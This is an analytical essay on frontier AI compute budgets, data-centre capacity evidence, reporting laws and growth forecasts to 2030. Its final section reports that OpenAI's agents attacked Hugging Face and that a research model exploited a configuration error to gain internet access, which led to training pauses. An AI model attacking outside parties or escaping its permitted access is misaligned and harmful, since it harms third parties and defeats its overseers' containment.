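Total compute budgets have recently grown faster than the cost of the largest training run. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. It spent $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to the amended prospectus, as reported in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. That was 4.3 times as much as in the same months of 2025.

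Subtracting the published totals from one another, and working back from the yearly growth rates, gives a figure for each quarter.

| Quarter | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $0.9 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.40 |
| April–June 2025 | $1.4 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.57 |
| July–September 2025 | $2.0 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.67 |
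| October–December 2025 | $2.9 billion | $2.0 billion | $0.70 |
| January–March 2026 | $3.4 billion | $4.7 billion | $1.40 |
| April–June 2026 | $5.6 billion | $11.6 billion | $2.08 |
| July–September 2026 | $9.9 billion | $17.0 billion | $1.72 |

Anthropic's compute bill grew more than tenfold in a year and a half, or about 4.8x a year. Its revenue grew much faster, so each dollar of compute brought in five times as much revenue in the second quarter of 2026 as in the first quarter of 2025. At OpenAI, by contrast, compute and revenue both grew about tenfold from 2023 to 2025, and Friar has argued that the company's revenue "directly tracks" its compute. Compute can limit how many customers a laboratory serves, but the prices it charges and the efficiency of its models also determine how much revenue it gets from the same machines.

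Anthropic's bill for the last quarter overstates the growth in its computing capacity, because $5 billion of it was for capacity on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. If the short-term capacity cost twice as much, the $9.9 billion bill bought what $7.4 billion would have bought at multi-year prices. If Anthropic also had no short-term capacity in the previous quarter, its computing capacity rose only about a third, while its bill rose 77%.

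These costs include more than chip rental. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* lists cloud fees, data-centre space, equipment leases and energy among them. They are still a much better record of a compute budget than a contract total, because they cover capacity that Anthropic received.

### What OpenAI spends

OpenAI's figures are less certain because it has no public prospectus. The leaked statement for 2025 shows total costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. If $2.6 billion of those payments was a 20% share of OpenAI's $13.07 billion in revenue, around $14 billion would remain, most of it presumably for computing. OpenAI also used other suppliers, so its total spending on computing was higher.

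If OpenAI spent the projected $9 billion on research compute in 2025, research made up at most about two-thirds of the bill, a share similar to Anthropic's. This estimate is rough because it compares a projection with an actual payment and leaves out OpenAI's other suppliers.

OpenAI's bill can also be used to check the capacity figures. If its capacity grew steadily from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025, it averaged about 1.1 gigawatts, so the $14 billion bill works out to roughly $12 billion per gigawatt for the year. Anthropic's spending in the last quarter of 2025 ran at nearly $12 billion a year. At OpenAI's cost per gigawatt, that would pay for only about 1 gigawatt, compared with the 1.4 gigawatts OpenAI attributed to Anthropic in its memo.

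The difference might be real, because Anthropic relies heavily on Google's and Amazon's chips, which may cost less per watt than Nvidia's, and some of its machines may have arrived too late in the year to add much to that year's spending. Otherwise the memo's figure is too high, which would be odd, since the company that wrote it wanted its rival's capacity to look small. Anthropic's spending is best read as evidence of a capacity between 1 and 1.4 gigawatts.

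The same prices can be used to make a rough estimate of capacity in 2026. Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI in the third quarter. If $2.5 billion of that was revenue share, the other $7.5 billion would pay for about 2.5 gigawatts at the 2025 price, from Microsoft alone. Anthropic's bill for the same quarter, adjusted as before for expensive short-term capacity, would cover about 2.5 to 3.5 gigawatts. Both laboratories were therefore probably using much more capacity by the autumn than in 2025, though rental prices may have changed enough to make these estimates very inaccurate.

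### Plans to 2030

In its memo, OpenAI set a target of 30 gigawatts by 2030. The company has said it will spend about $600 billion on infrastructure through that year, less than half of the $1.4 trillion in commitments it had announced in 2025. Its capacity would have to grow 1.7x a year to go from 1.9 to 30 gigawatts in five years. At its recent rate of 3.1x a year, OpenAI would reach 30 gigawatts by the middle of 2028.

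The two parts of the plan are consistent. If capacity grew at a steady rate to 30 gigawatts at the end of 2030, OpenAI would use about 51 gigawatt-years of capacity by then. Spending $600 billion would mean paying just under $12 billion per gigawatt-year, about the same as in 2025, so the plan works only if prices don't rise. The $600 billion is also less than the total of OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft and Amazon and the $300 billion reported for Oracle, which come to almost $690 billion. Some of that spending must fall after 2030, or OpenAI must expect to renegotiate.

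OpenAI's memo gave Anthropic's planned capacity as 7 to 8 gigawatts by the end of 2027, up from 1.4 gigawatts, or growth of about 2.3x a year. Anthropic's contracts make this plausible. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts together would cost an average of $103 billion a year after delivery. At $12 billion a gigawatt, that would pay for 8.6 gigawatts, or more if Anthropic's chips are cheaper.

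The total of Anthropic's commitments has been a moving target:

- Reuters reported at least $518 billion over a decade in September, from a confidential draft of the prospectus. About 80% of it was payable whether or not Anthropic used the machines, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.
- The first public version left the total blank. Forlini counted $542–567 billion, while Tom's Hardware added up the individual deals, including upper limits and estimates, and reached $782–807 billion.
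- The amendment of 2 November filled the blank with $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives a slightly higher total of $900.9 billion, plus $150–175 billion in agreements without fixed amounts.

The amended figure is the best of these for commitments at the start of November, but it is not a forecast of spending. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) notes that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is conditional or comes with a right to terminate. For example, Anthropic can leave the SpaceX deals on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. The remaining $682 billion is firmer, but spending it still depends on Anthropic finding the money and its suppliers delivering.

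Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion of the total in the twelve months from October 2026. Its compute bill for the previous twelve months was about $21.7 billion, so the contracts imply roughly a threefold increase, unless some of the payments are for later years' capacity. At the end of September it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover the year's payments. About $447.5 billion of the total, including the first $69.8 billion, is due by the end of 2030, so payments would average $116 billion a year after the first twelve months. The rest is due by 2045.

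## Other evidence open to outsiders, and its limits

Most of the capacity figures so far came from a laboratory, one of its suppliers or a competitor, which all have something to gain from them. But a data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide. Its builder needs permits, its chips appear in a supplier's sales figures, and the companies involved may have to publish documents for a court or for investors. Outsiders can use this evidence to check claims about capacity and spending, but they can learn little from it about the training compute of a particular model.

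### Satellite images and permits

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a site's cooling equipment limits how much power its computers can draw. At most modern AI data centres this equipment stands around the building or on the roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database describes how to recognise such a site from above by its rows of rectangular units with fans on top, backup diesel generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Epoch AI found an Amazon site in Madison County, Mississippi, by comparing new buildings there with a known Amazon data centre in Indiana.

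To estimate the capacity of a cooling unit, Epoch AI uses the number and diameter of its fans and the space it takes up, based on the specifications of hundreds of products. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the servers and network can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

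At Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the images show seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit for the building states a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, and by the industry's usual conversion every 3 gallons a minute remove 4,396 watts of heat:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The model is rarely that accurate. Its estimates have fallen between 77% and 118% of other reference values. Epoch AI tuned the model partly on those values, so a fairer guide to its accuracy is Epoch AI's judgement that an estimate of IT power has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

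Mistaking the type of equipment causes larger errors. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. A standard Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside.

Permit applications provide some of the missing information. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators and any gas turbines, and local governments often put the applications online. According to Cleanview, a firm that tracks data-centre and power projects, these applications often list turbine models and capacities that press releases leave out. They can also predate a project's announcement. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the developer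 Crusoe applied to build a 360-megawatt gas plant in Abilene, Texas, five months before OpenAI announced Stargate.

However, a permit describes a plan, and the applicant may have reason to understate its size, because a project that doesn't qualify for a "minor" pollution permit needs a "major" one, which can take years. Backup generators are also becoming a less reliable guide, because the largest AI sites increasingly install fewer than they would need to run at full power.

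### Eight buildings in Abilene

The Abilene site has eight buildings. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI has six sources for the total power of each building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Crusoe had reported 103 megawatts of IT power per building. To convert this to chips, Epoch AI's method divides by the rated power of one chip and by 1.74, which allows for the rest of the server and the other IT equipment. For GB200s that gives:

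103 × 10⁶ W ÷ (1,200 W × 1.74) ≈ 49,300 chips

This is close to the 50,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the first building. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives the evidence for when each building began operating.

| Date | Evidence | IT power in operation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Crusoe announced that the first phase was live; an image showed building 1 finished and work continuing at building 2 | 103 MW |
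| December 2025 | Completion date for building 2 in a state filing, consistent with later images | 206 MW |
| May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in March, but in April Oracle said only 200 MW was operational; Epoch AI allowed another month | 412 MW |
| September 2026 | Oracle told investors it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW | 618 MW |
| November 2026 | Extrapolation from the pace of the earlier buildings | 824 MW |

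Images can date a building's construction well but are much worse at showing when the computers inside start work. The May date is probably too early, because Cleanview cites a June press release from Crusoe in which buildings 3 and 4 were not yet online. The permits for those buildings had given a March date.

The November figure is the weakest. Epoch AI reasoned that building 8 looked in March much as building 3 had the previous September, seven months before building 3 started in April. But its own timeline has building 3 starting in late May, which would move building 8 to late November. The latest image is from July, and Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings.

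Oracle's 618 megawatts is exactly six times Crusoe's 103. Since both companies work on the project, the match is good evidence that Oracle has delivered six buildings, but it adds little about the power of each. Capacity also does not show how much computing OpenAI got. Cleanview cites reporting by The Information that the site went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of power and cooling problems.

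Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Many sites below 100 megawatts are probably missing. Satellite images don't show who uses a building. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, so outsiders can check the arithmetic more easily than the identification of the equipment. SemiAnalysis sells access to a similar model.

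### A census of AI supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) has the best data on individual machines for measuring growth over several years. It covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, with data mostly from company announcements, the Top500 list and Epoch AI's database of models. To be included, a system had to be on a single campus and have at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time.

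Trends fitted to the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up show performance growing 2.5x a year (90% interval 2.4x to 2.7x), or doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6x a year. Hardware cost rose 1.9x a year and power 2.0x.

Measuring the top ten machines gives a different growth rate from measuring only the leader. In January 2019 the leader was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 V100s, and in March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and H200s. Colossus was about 58 times as fast, or growth of only 1.9x a year. Summit was unusually powerful for its time, so comparing the two leaders understates how fast the rest of the top ten grew.

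Pilz and colleagues found that the computing power of leading company-owned systems grew 2.7x a year. Epoch AI's study of frontier models found that training runs also lengthened by about 1.5x a year. Multiplying the two gives growth in training compute of 4.1x a year, close to the 4.2x that Epoch AI measured. The agreement is encouraging, but the two studies are not fully independent, because Pilz and colleagues found some of their systems through reports of training runs.

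Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and the coverage is uneven. It includes 43% of the H100s that Meta was reported to own at the end of 2024, about 5% of Google's and none of Amazon's. It covers less than 4% of Google's own TPUs. They could match only about half of the 25 largest training runs to a machine, and found none for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

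They attribute the gaps largely to incentives. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to many customers and benefit when those customers publicise their machines, while Google has little reason to describe TPUs it keeps for its own data centres. A company may announce one enormous cluster to attract investors and say nothing about the rest, and Chinese owners may fear attention from American regulators. If the undisclosed machines have grown faster than the public ones, 2.5x a year is too low. The dates are also uncertain, because the dataset usually records when someone first reported a system, which may be months after it started up.

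### Counting chips as they are sold

Chip sales cover the whole market, including unannounced machines, so total sales set an upper limit on the combined capacity of all laboratories. That limit helps to show that OpenAI's claim of 10 gigawatts in April 2026 can't have referred to machines in operation.

Chip makers rarely publish the number of chips they sell. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales data starts from the revenue that Nvidia and AMD report, splits it among types of chip, and uses average prices to convert it to numbers of chips. The revenue is audited, but the prices and the split are estimates. Revenue of $10 billion from one type of chip implies sales of about 333,000 chips at an average price of $30,000, or 250,000 at $40,000. Pilz and colleagues found public evidence for anywhere from 2.5 to 4.5 million H100s and H200s made by the end of 2024.

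The mix of chips Nvidia sells also changes quickly. The Decoder reported that by January 2026 the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth. An analyst who assumed the wrong mix would miscalculate computing power even with exact revenue figures.

Sales are even harder to estimate for companies that design chips for their own use. Google is the most important of these companies. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and that its own TPUs provide around three-quarters of that. This gives only a very loose upper limit on Google DeepMind's capacity, because Google also rents chips to Anthropic and others.

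Knowing who owns the chips is not enough to compare the laboratories. Among independent developers of frontier models, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* shows separate holdings only for xAI, since OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent. Even xAI's figure includes chips that SpaceX rents to Anthropic. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a May 2026 agreement lets Anthropic use all of the original Colossus, equivalent to 276,000 H100s.

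### Court exhibits, tax returns and share prospectuses

The emails in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI are reliable evidence of what executives told one another, but not necessarily of the facts they discussed. Microsoft's staff were guessing at Amazon's terms, and Sutskever was guessing at Google's GPUs while asking for more of his own. The emails were not written under oath. Nadella testified under oath, but years after the events. Both sides chose documents that helped their case, and OpenAI published some of the emails itself. It also took about eight years for the terms of the 2016 Azure deal to come out.

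OpenAI's tax returns are more dependable evidence of spending, because an officer signs each one under penalty of perjury. But they appear long after the year they describe. They also cover the non-profit, so they could no longer show OpenAI's full computing bill after it moved its main work into a company in 2019.

A share prospectus is stronger evidence, because auditors check the yearly accounts and investors can sue over a serious misstatement. But the audit doesn't cover power capacity, and the company has considerable freedom to choose which operating figures to include. It can also black out commercially sensitive terms in the contracts it attaches.

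SpaceX's amended 2026 prospectus, the *S-1/A*, describes Colossus 2 as part of a "gigawatt-scale" training cluster. The glossary defines the term as covering facilities "designed to" generate, transmit or consume about a gigawatt, so the description can be accurate while the site still draws far less.

An earlier draft of SpaceX's IPO filing put the cost of the first two Colossus 2 clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, but the company later removed the figure, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. At 430 megawatts, the clusters would have cost $1.16 billion. Morningstar concluded that SpaceX could recover its investment in under a month from the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic was to pay it for computing.

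That figure almost certainly leaves out the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the same two clusters cost $18.6 billion with chips included. At $1.25 billion a month, recovering that would take about 15 months, before running costs. SpaceX may have deleted its own figure because it was so easy to misread, or because it revealed too much about the company's costs.

### What the law requires developers to report

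Several laws use training compute to decide which developers they apply to. None of them gives the public a FLOP figure.

| Law | Threshold | What the developer must report, and to whom | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks; technical documents, including training compute, to its AI Office on request | A list of models with systemic risk, which the Commission has to publish, without their compute |
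| US executive order of October 2023, rescinded in January 2025 | 10²⁶ operations for a model; 10²⁰ a second for a cluster | Training plans, safety tests, and the location and total computing power of large clusters, to the federal government | Nothing |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations | Serious safety incidents, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A report on each new frontier model and, from the largest developers, a safety framework |
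| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Serious safety incidents, to the state within 72 hours | A safety framework from the largest developers |

The American order was the only one of the four to cover computing clusters as well as models. Its cluster threshold was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at peak 16-bit speed, or half as many at peak 8-bit speed, so Colossus would have exceeded it. The order would also have required xAI and OpenAI to report their plans for Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, both of which Epoch AI estimates at more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump rescinded the order a month before the two models came out.

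At best, a threshold shows whether a model is above or below it. Even that is hard to infer from California's public reports, because developers publish similar documents for models below 10²⁶ FLOP. The European documents would be far more informative, but developers send them to regulators in confidence. Developers also count their own compute, and a developer whose model is close to the threshold has an incentive to leave out doubtful items, such as the compute used to generate synthetic data.

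### Checking the claims about Colossus 2

On 17 January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 in Memphis was operational, called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world", and said it would be upgraded to 1.5 gigawatts in April. Epoch AI disagreed two days later. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026) reports that satellite images showed about 350 megawatts of cooling, too little to run the advertised 550,000 GPUs at full power even in winter. Epoch AI expected the site to reach a gigawatt in May.

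Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the site's IT power at only 239 megawatts that January, about a quarter of the gigawatt Musk announced. By mid-June it had reached 946 megawatts, and the whole site, including cooling and other equipment, could probably draw more than a gigawatt. Musk's announcement was therefore about four or five months early. A later Epoch AI ranking lists 1,246 megawatts of IT power, still short of 1.5 gigawatts on that measure.

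SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Epoch AI, made the more careful claim that the first cluster had about 110,000 GB200s and 210 megawatts of "compute power". Outsiders can check the power figure against chiller counts made before the filing. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* counted 119 chillers on site by 22 August 2025, and Epoch AI counted 121 in an image from 8 September. Both put the cooling capacity at roughly 200 megawatts, within 5% of the company's figure.

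The match is less exact if "compute power" means the GPU servers alone, as Epoch AI believes. Adding 14% for other IT equipment raises the total to 239 megawatts, and the chillers could have handled at most 84% of that heat. The gap is still well within the method's usual error, and xAI may have added chillers before the cluster opened in October.

The figure for June is a weaker test, because Epoch AI based its 946 megawatts on the prospectus and used the images to confirm that SpaceX had completed the planned expansion. Its estimate from the cooling equipment alone was about 850 megawatts, 10% less. Outsiders also can't tell from the chillers what the machines were computing or for whom. By August, Epoch AI listed Anthropic and Cursor, which makes programming software, as users of the site alongside SpaceX's own AI division.

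## Whether past growth supports a forecast of further growth

Satellite images can show what has been built at a site, but most of the machines covered by a forecast for 2030 don't exist yet. The usual forecast is that training compute will keep growing 4x to 5x a year. It relies on the premises that this rate has held for years under several definitions, that its causes can continue, and that developers will keep paying for it.

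The first premise is roughly true but proves little by itself. OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months also fitted five years of data, but growth fell below that rate almost immediately afterwards. The newer rate has a longer record and matched the estimate for Grok 4, but GPT-6 Astra probably used only about a third of the compute that 4x a year implied. Small differences in the rate also lead to large differences by 2030. Projecting from Grok 4 to the end of that year gives 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at 3x a year, about 10³⁰ at 4x and about 3 × 10³⁰ at 5x.

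### How long a training run can last

Epoch AI attributes about a third of the past growth to longer training runs. However, each year runs have become 1.4x longer and their compute has grown 4.8x, so on a logarithmic scale length accounts for only about a fifth of the growth.

Runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer fixes the chips and much of the method at the start and so misses the better ones that arrive later. Suppose the effective compute per day available to a new run grows at a continuous rate of g a year. A run that must finish on a given date and lasts L years has to start L years earlier, so its total compute is proportional to:

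L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. If the computing speed available at the start of a run grows 3.4x a year, g is ln 3.4, or 1.22, and the best length is about ten months. If better algorithms also double what each operation achieves every year, g is 1.92 and the best length is just over six months. The calculation leaves out improvements that developers can make partway through a run, but the second result is close to the six-month limit in Epoch AI's most aggressive scenario.

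A training run of more than a year makes sense only if combined growth in hardware, algorithms and investment is less than 2.7x a year. Runs could therefore get longer if all three slowed down. Competition discourages long runs, however, because rivals would release several models before one finished.

If Grok 4's training run took 102 days, growth in run length of 1.4x a year would mean that runs last six months in spring 2027 and a year in 2029. Epoch AI's central estimate for when runs reach a year is March 2029, with a 90% interval from February 2028 to November 2030.

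Once length stops rising, the remaining growth is:

4.8 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 3.4x a year

Epoch AI also calculated how much compute each model's hardware could have supplied in a full year, and found that this grew 3.2x a year (interval 2.3x to 4.3x). But it separately estimates that the computing power used for frontier training grew 2.4x a year. Multiplying that by 1.4x for longer training runs gives 3.4x in total, well below 4.8x, so the estimates are not fully consistent. A range of 2.4x to 3.4x a year seems fair for runs of constant length. Even at the top of that range, five years of growth would produce less than a fifth of the compute that 4.8x a year would.

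This limit affects only training compute. A laboratory that ends a run sooner can use the same machines for the next one, so its capacity and spending need not change.

### What could be built by 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each of several constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run, FLOP |
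|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips available for training | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is the unavoidable delay as results pass through a model. Larger models require more sequential steps, and processing more text at once makes up for the added delay only to a point.

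Epoch AI concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would run short first, followed by chips. The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which used 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other equipment, they needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long:

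27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW

Llama's training run took 72 days, so the 2030 run would last about seven months. If it lasted only 72 days, it would need 17 gigawatts. Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, later estimated that the largest runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts.

Growing from Grok 4's compute to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 3.8x a year to get there by the start of 2030, or 3.0x a year by the end of 2030. The study therefore supports a forecast of 3x to 4x a year. Growth of 5x a year would require more compute by the end of 2030 than even the highest power estimate in the table allows.

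The power estimates now look low. They assumed that all AI data centres in the United States would have about 30 gigawatts by 2030, and OpenAI alone now wants that much. A target is weak evidence, but construction has also been fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Chip production is rising too. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter. Those shipments exceeded OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025.

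However, the largest site may not grow much for a while. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one site had grown 3.3x a year since August 2024, but expected nothing much larger than Colossus 2, at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, until the second half of 2027. Two sites of about 3.5 million should follow around the end of that year. If a developer used all of Colossus 2 for 100 days at 40% utilisation, it would get:

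1.1 × 10⁶ × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.40 × 100 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is just enough for the 4x line in December 2026. By October 2027 the line reaches 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which would take Colossus 2 almost 320 days. To stay on the line through 2027, a developer would probably have to use 8-bit arithmetic or link several sites, which Epoch AI calls uncommon.

Delays are the main evidence against the supply forecasts. Cleanview reports that in March 2026 New Mexico's land office blocked a gas pipeline for a 2.45-gigawatt Stargate site, and that manufacturers of the most efficient gas turbines were quoting waits of up to seven years. OpenAI also cancelled an expansion at Abilene that month. But Microsoft took over the expansion, and Amazon's site for Anthropic in Indiana passed a gigawatt in March on grid power. So far, these delays have changed which laboratory gets its machines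 first more than they have reduced the total.

Memory is another possible bottleneck. Alderson, in *Is the AI compute crunch here?*, notes that the price of a common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, and expects shortages until new factories open in 2028. The memory attached to AI chips is a different product, so this price increase is only indirect evidence.

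Worldwide, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

### Who pays

OpenAI has outgrown the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. In 2025 its computing power grew about 4x, while the world's grew about 3x. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and keep up that lead for five years:

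20% × (4 ÷ 3)⁵ ≈ 84%

After that, they could not grow much faster than chip production. If sales kept growing 2.5x a year, the total stock would eventually grow at that rate too. Epoch AI estimates that sustaining 4x growth would require more than doubling investment in AI chips and data centres every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, doubling every year would bring investment to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of current annual world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI sharply accelerated economic growth.

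Money seems less of a problem in the next year or two. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces almost $50 billion of debt raised for an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for over a gigawatt of TPUs, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stops paying. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such guarantee and pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. Another $15.2 billion is funding five data centres, and Google is partly guaranteeing the rent.

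Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right, but the example shows how much lenders rely on guarantees from suppliers that profit from the expansion. A fall in demand for AI would hurt those suppliers just when they had to honour the guarantees.

Others already see capital as the main bottleneck. The Information cites an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, which would put OpenAI's 30 gigawatts at up to $1.5 trillion. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money or use up savings to keep spending more. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's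 release, or grown about 1.5x a year. The cost of the largest training runs has grown faster, at 2.4x to 3.5x a year, and can't do so indefinitely unless the companies' spending speeds up.

In May 2025 Epoch AI projected that staying on trend would require a $200 billion cluster by 2030. In its low scenario, where AI progress disappoints investors, the largest cluster levelled off at $30 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Indiana site has already cost about $35 billion. The comparison is loose because the $35 billion includes more than computing hardware and Anthropic may not use the whole site for a single training run. Still, the low scenario now looks too low for what companies will build, though it may still be accurate for the largest training run.

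### Other uses for the machines

Epoch AI's power forecast assumed that the best-supplied company might put up to 80% of its AI capacity into one run. Astra's chips, about 100,000 of them, were equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or 15% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025 and a smaller share of what it had by September 2026. OpenAI could therefore have made its largest run several times bigger without adding chips, but it evidently preferred to use the rest of its capacity for other things.

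Laboratories need computing power to serve customers as well as to train models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes Anthropic's paying customers running into usage limits and outages. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains that ten times as much use costs the provider roughly ten times as much. A laboratory short of chips therefore has to give up sales to enlarge a training run.

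Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects slower progress because reinforcement learning is inefficient. A model gets feedback on every token in pre-training, but only once per attempt in reinforcement learning. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, a post on LessWrong, cites his estimate that reinforcement learning is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less efficient, and adds that the resulting skills transfer less well to other tasks. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+" rather than in 2026. He acknowledged that a lot of new compute was still arriving and that researchers might improve the methods.

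Ord's forecast is about what compute achieves, so it doesn't directly predict that compute will grow more slowly. An inefficient method can even increase training compute for a time, as when xAI used ten times as much reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Growth in compute would slow only once developers or their investors decided that the gains were no longer worth the cost.

*Slowdown After 2028*, another forum post, predicts that growth in training compute itself will slow by a factor of three to four after 2027–2029. Annual growth would fall from 4–5x to about 1.4–1.7x, close to what better chips provide when spending is flat. The post also predicts that natural text will run out around then, and suggests that training models to reason may mostly bring out abilities they already have.

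Text is not the only source of training data. Epoch AI thinks images, video and audio could triple the supply, and that models could generate more. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth in compute, investment and energy will probably continue until 2030. It names investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as credible reasons for a slowdown, and says automated research could also change the trend. The case for continued growth is stronger for computing capacity than for the largest training run. Suppliers are already delivering chips under signed contracts, whereas the largest run has probably fallen behind the trend even without a shortage of data.

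### The pauses of 2026

The supply estimates don't allow for a developer that stops training because its models have become dangerous. OpenAI did so twice in 2026. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI acted after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it had judged that Astra posed a critical cybersecurity risk. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the large run restarted on 28 August.

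In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had tightened security and barred internet access. New models have continued to appear. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists tests, published on 17 November, of GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2.

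The two pauses add up to 25 days. If they delayed all of OpenAI's training by that long, the loss at 4x growth a year would be:

4^(25/365) ≈ 1.10, or about 10%

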